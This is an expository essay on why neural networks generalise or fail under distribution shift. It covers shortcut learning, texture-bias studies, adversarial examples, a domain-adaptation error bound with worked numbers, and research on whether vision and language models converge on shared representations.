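A network that depends on a misleading cue, as Clever Hans did, fails once the cue is gone. Other networks keep working on inputs, and even tasks, that they were not trained on. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who joined a network trained on pictures to a language model through a single table of weights. The combined network could caption pictures and answer questions about them.

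Shared structure between the two tasks, captured by the representations learned for one of them, better explains why the captions fit the pictures than observation or mimicry does. People tend to use similar words for things that look similar, so a network that places similar pictures close together also tends to group pictures with similar descriptions, which makes describing them easier. The language model had never received a picture, so saying that it had observed something similar before doesn't explain the fit. Saying that it mimics its data explains only why the captions are in good English.

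When training on one task improves a network's performance on another, researchers call the improvement transfer. To demonstrate it, they have to compare the network with one that lacks the earlier training, since that network might have learned the new task just as well.

### Cats on sofas and dogs on lawns

Suppose researchers train a network to tell cats from dogs. Most of the cats in the training photographs are on sofas and most of the dogs are on lawns, so the background alone gives the right label 95% of the time. The animal's shape gives the right label 90% of the time, because some animals are curled up or half hidden. An animal shelter then uses the network on its own photographs, where either animal may be on either background. In these photographs, the background gives the right label only 50% of the time, while shape still gives it 90% of the time. This kind of difference between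 the training data and the data the network is later used on is called a distribution shift.

| What the network uses | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the shelter |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 50% |
| Shape | 90% | 90% |
| Both, with the best weights for the training data | 95% | 50% |
| Both, with the background's weight set to 0 | 90% | 90% |

The network that uses the background looks better until it reaches the shelter, even on held-out photographs from the training collection.

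A real network would probably use both cues. Count each cue as +1 when it points to a cat and −1 when it points to a dog, and assume that the two go wrong independently. The best weight for a cue is then the logarithm of the odds that it is right, which is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 for the background and ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.20 for shape:

score = 2.94 × background + 2.20 × shape

Using shape as well as the background lowers the average training loss from 0.20 to 0.12, so the network learns to use shape. A positive score means "cat", but a cat on a lawn scores −2.94 (background) + 2.20 (shape) = −0.74, so the network labels it a dog. The background determines the label whenever the two cues conflict, so this network gives the same labels as one that ignores shape.

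The network still has the information about shape. If someone sets the background's weight to 0, accuracy in the shelter rises from 50% to 90%, even though the network has learned nothing new about cats. Researchers can get a similar result by retraining only the last layer on some of the shelter's photographs. The same shape features might also help with a different task where sofas aren't useful, such as telling kittens from adult cats.

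All four networks in the table could have received the same photographs, so "it has seen thousands of cats" is equally true of a network that scores 50% in the shelter and one that scores 90%. If mimicking means matching the labels in the training data, the network that relies on sofas is a better mimic than the one that relies on shape.

### Shortcuts, textures and invisible changes

A shortcut is a rule, like "a sofa means a cat", that works on the training data for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere. The best-known suspected shortcut is texture. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. People mostly named the shape, whereas standard networks mostly named the texture. Many researchers concluded that such networks identify a cat by its fur and make little use of its outline.

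Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, find several faults in that experiment. The supposed texture also included colour and pieces of outline. It often filled the background as well as the object, so the picture contained more evidence for the texture's label than for the shape's. Participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

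Burgert and colleagues disrupted one kind of information in pictures at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept. After basic training, ResNet50, a standard network, kept 80% when they smoothed away texture and 83% when they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline. It kept only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up smaller parts, while people kept 76%. After a modern training procedure, the same network kept 62% with the 6 × 6 grid, so much of the weakness came from the training rather than the design.

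These results count against a general bias towards texture. But they don't support saying that the older network recognised cats "by their shape", because most readers would take "shape" to mean the outline, which the network hardly needed. Most of the pictures in the experiment were ones that a ResNet50 had labelled with high confidence, and harder pictures might give different figures.

A cue that is a shortcut for one purpose can be the right cue for another. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite images relied more on texture and networks for medical images more on colour. A wheat field has no characteristic outline from above, so texture is a sensible cue for recognising it. An earlier paper, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), distinguishes how far a network represents shape from how much shape contributes to its decisions.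 This distinction matters for the network that classifies a cat on a lawn as a dog, because it represents the cat's shape but gives other cues more weight.

People can't see some of the cues that networks use. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a network could mislabel a picture after changes too small for anyone to notice. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. Tiny changes can have a large effect because a picture contains so many numbers. A 224 × 224 picture in three colours has 150,528 of them. If a network adds them up with weights of 1 and −1, shifting each number by 0.01 in the direction of its weight moves the sum by about 1,505. Training on altered pictures makes these errors less common but doesn't eliminate them, and it usually reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures.

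In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the cues involved can be genuine. They made invisible changes to pictures until a network mislabeled them, for example calling a dog a "cat", and then trained new networks on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. To a person, this training set was full of mistakes, yet the new networks did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The invisible patterns must therefore have been regularities that hold for real cats too, much like those of Boge's "actually smart Hans". It is fair to say that such a network has learned something about pictures of cats, but saying that it "sees cats" will lead readers to infer wrongly that it can fail only where a person might.

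### A limit on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one kind of data will do well on another. They call the training data the source and the new data the target, and prove an upper bound on the target error of any rule h that the network could learn:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ × divergence + best joint error

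Each error is the share of answers that are wrong. Any two rules the network could learn disagree on some share of the source examples and some share of the target examples. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two shares for any pair of rules. Researchers can estimate it without labels, because checking whether two rules disagree does not require knowing the right answer. The best joint error is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule achieves.

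To prove the bound, let h* be the rule with the lowest joint error. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these limits gives the bound.

Suppose the network for cats and dogs could learn only two rules, one for the background and one for shape. In training, the rules give different answers when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14% of the time. In the shelter, they give different answers 50% of the time, so half the divergence is 0.50 − 0.14 = 0.36. The shape rule has the lower joint error, 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, compared with 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55 for the background rule.

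| | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Half the divergence | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Best joint error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Upper bound on target error | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Actual target error | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The bound is correct for both rules, but anyone who chose the rule with the lower bound would choose the background rule, which does much worse in the shelter. The background rule has the lower bound only because its source error is lower; nothing else differs between the columns.

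The bound is more useful for comparing representations. If the representation discards the background, only the shape rule remains, so the divergence is 0 and the bound falls to 0.10 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.30. A representation can also discard too much. If the only remaining rule is "always say cat", and half the animals are dogs, the divergence is again 0, but the best joint error is 1, so the bound exceeds 100% and is worthless. A good representation for transfer makes source and target look alike while keeping the information both tasks require.

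The bound also has limitations. It assumes that the task stays the same, so it covers telling cats from dogs in a new place but not the step from labelling pictures to captioning them. Nobody can calculate the best joint error without labels from the target. The version above ignores the error from having a limited number of training examples, but a related bound in *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) has a separate term for it. A large network can learn so many rules that some pair of them will agree on nearly all the source data and disagree on nearly all the target data. The bound then permits almost any error, so it can't explain why large networks often do well after a shift.

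### Do different networks learn the same structure?

If tasks share structure because the world has it, separately trained networks might develop similar representations. In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", Huh and colleagues propose that they do, and that the representations become more alike as the networks become more capable. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In the hypothesis, pictures and texts are the shadows, and networks converge on a statistical model of the reality that produces them.

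Huh and colleagues compare networks by how each one relates the same items to one another. They can't compare individual activations, because the networks' representation spaces have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions. For every captioned picture, they find the ten pictures closest to it in a vision network's space and the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model's space. If three of those captions belong to three of those pictures, the overlap is 0.3. The score is the average overlap over all the captioned pictures, so two networks with identical neighbours would score 1.

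Huh and colleagues found that better language models shared more neighbours with vision networks on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The highest score was 0.16, meaning that an average of 1.6 neighbours in ten matched. Chance would give about 0.01 with 1,024 items, so the overlap is real, but they leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment. They also compared 78 vision networks and found that those that transferred well to many tasks resembled one another more than those that transferred poorly.

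One reason they offer is that few representations serve many tasks at once, so networks trained on more tasks have fewer options. They accept that a network built for a single purpose may do better with shortcuts. They also give a mathematical argument based on pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

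Suppose 10% of scenes contain a cat, 20% contain a sofa and 6% contain both. If cats and sofas appeared independently, 2% of scenes would contain both. The actual rate is three times that, so the PMI is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Huh and colleagues show that certain networks, trained to distinguish things that occur together from random pairs, learn representations whose similarities equal the PMI plus a constant. If photographs and captions both recorded everything in each scene, the PMI would be 1.10 in both, and a network trained on either would learn the same similarities.

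Real captions leave things out. If writers mention the sofa in only a third of the scenes where it appears with a cat, but always mention it otherwise, cats and sofas appear together in 2% of captions and sofas in 16%. The PMI drops to ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22. Pictures leave things out too, and Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech." They suggest that networks align only as far as their data share information, and found that more detailed captions increased the overlap.

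### Shuffled captions and larger collections

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Some similarity measures score unrelated representations higher when they have more dimensions. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks therefore have 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600.

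To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and calculated the score again. Repeating this many times shows what chance alone can produce. They set a threshold near the top of those chance scores and rescaled:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (maximum score − threshold)

Suppose a small model scores 0.19 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.37 with a threshold of 0.30. Their calibrated scores are 0.09/0.90 and 0.07/0.70, which both equal 0.10, so the large model has no advantage after calibration.

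Something like this happened to measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. For centred kernel alignment (CKA), the best known of them, the correlation between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the overall layout or the distances.

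Even the agreement about neighbours is rather coarse. The ten nearest items are the closest 1% of a collection of 1,024, but only the closest one in 1.5 million of a collection of 15 million. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection in this way in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap between a vision network's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The two can make different but reasonable choices. Given a photograph of a car, the vision network may find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car in any pose.

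A stricter test lowers most scores, so the fall alone is weak evidence, but pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the overlap between vision and language stayed about the same at every collection size. More detailed captions helped only up to 100–250 words. Vision networks and language models seem to agree on broad categories but to arrange the items within them differently.

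Researchers have not settled whether the overall layout also converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) connected all the items in each space with the shortest possible network of links, then compared which items were linked in each space. After calibration, agreement on these links also increased with model size, which the paper takes as evidence of global convergence. The agreement mostly disappeared when the links also had to have similar lengths. Under one strict setting, a 1% mismatch in length reduced a link's contribution to 37%, and less than 6% of the original score remained.

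*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) weakens both this result and the earlier one. About 88% of the links shared by a vision network and a language model joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so You and colleagues' global measure is largely a local one. The problem with Gröger and colleagues' correction is that it sets the threshold for the best match from whichever pair of layers has the highest chance score, even if the best match came from another pair. In the LLaMA family of language models, this turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA into −0.85, although that family had only three sizes. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families they tested.

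Other ways of preparing the data gave different results. One reversed the trend in another family at a fixed layer, from 0.70 to −1.00. Because the result depends so much on the method, it doesn't establish whether networks converge globally. The claim that vision and language networks share many coarse neighbours is much safer, because every one of these studies found it.

### Translating one model's embeddings into another's

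Shared structure can also be useful even if the global question is unanswered. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a program called vec2vec that converts one text model's embeddings into another's. The usual method is to run the same passages through both models and fit a conversion to the resulting pairs of embeddings. Vec2vec instead received a million embeddings from each model, made from different passages, and had to match the two clouds of points by their shape.

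Jha and colleagues trained their converter to meet several conditions at once. Converted embeddings had to be hard to tell from the second model's own, converting an embedding there and back had to return roughly the original, and passages that were similar before conversion had to stay similar afterwards. They then converted the embedding of a new passage and checked which of 8,192 embeddings from the second model was closest. Depending on the models, the closest was the second model's embedding of the same passage 82–100% of the time. Without conversion, the closest embedding was nearly always the right one for some closely related models, but almost never for most pairs.

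A distribution shift also affected vec2vec, which had trained on search queries and passages from Wikipedia. For one pair of models, the score fell from 95% to 8% on medical records. The right record still ranked about 346th out of 8,192 on average, compared with about 4,096th by chance. The conversion had preserved roughly what kind of record it was, but usually not enough detail to identify the exact record.

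This means a leaked database of embeddings can reveal private information even to someone without the model that made them. Jha and colleagues could infer the topics of emails from such embeddings after converting them. "Translates" is a good word for what vec2vec does, as long as readers don't infer that it works from the meaning of the passages, which it never receives.

### Agreement and reality

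None of this shows that networks have reached the reality outside Plato's cave. *Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence for convergence but points out that the mathematics only compares relations between items, and that Plato's ideal reality is added to it. Huh and colleagues partly allow for this, since the "events" in their argument can be any variable that indexes the observations and need not have any further physical meaning.

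According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have almost the same position relative to other words, close to those for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons fit the same pattern. Since dragons don't exist, this shared structure must come from what people write and draw.

Patterns in how people write may also explain much of the agreement between language models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models and found that words on related topics clustered reliably in three, but synonyms that look nothing alike clustered reliably in only one. The paper suggests that the models share the statistics of which words occur together more than an abstract grasp of meaning, but leaves the question open.

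Agreement between networks also doesn't settle what their representations are about. Two networks that both sorted the shelter's photographs by background would give each photograph nearly the same neighbours, and both would be wrong about half the animals. If a pattern of activations occurs with horses and also with cows on dark nights, it might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "horse or cow on a dark night" and always be right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of alignment can't resolve it, and that a stronger hypothesis would need to include what a system uses the representation for.

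The relational reading can be taken too far as well. A map built only from taxi journey times would contain only relations, but they would be relations between real places. Something similar seems to happen with colour. Huh and colleagues found that similarities between colours learned from which colour words occur together in text roughly match those learned from which colours occur together in photographs. Both resemble the way people judge colours. A model trained only on text has therefore picked up some facts about colour as people see it.

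The evidence that these similarities concern colour comes from comparing them with human judgements. Agreement between the networks could not have provided it, because two networks trained on Percival Lowell's papers would probably also agree closely about which Martian canals lie next to each other, even though the canals don't exist.
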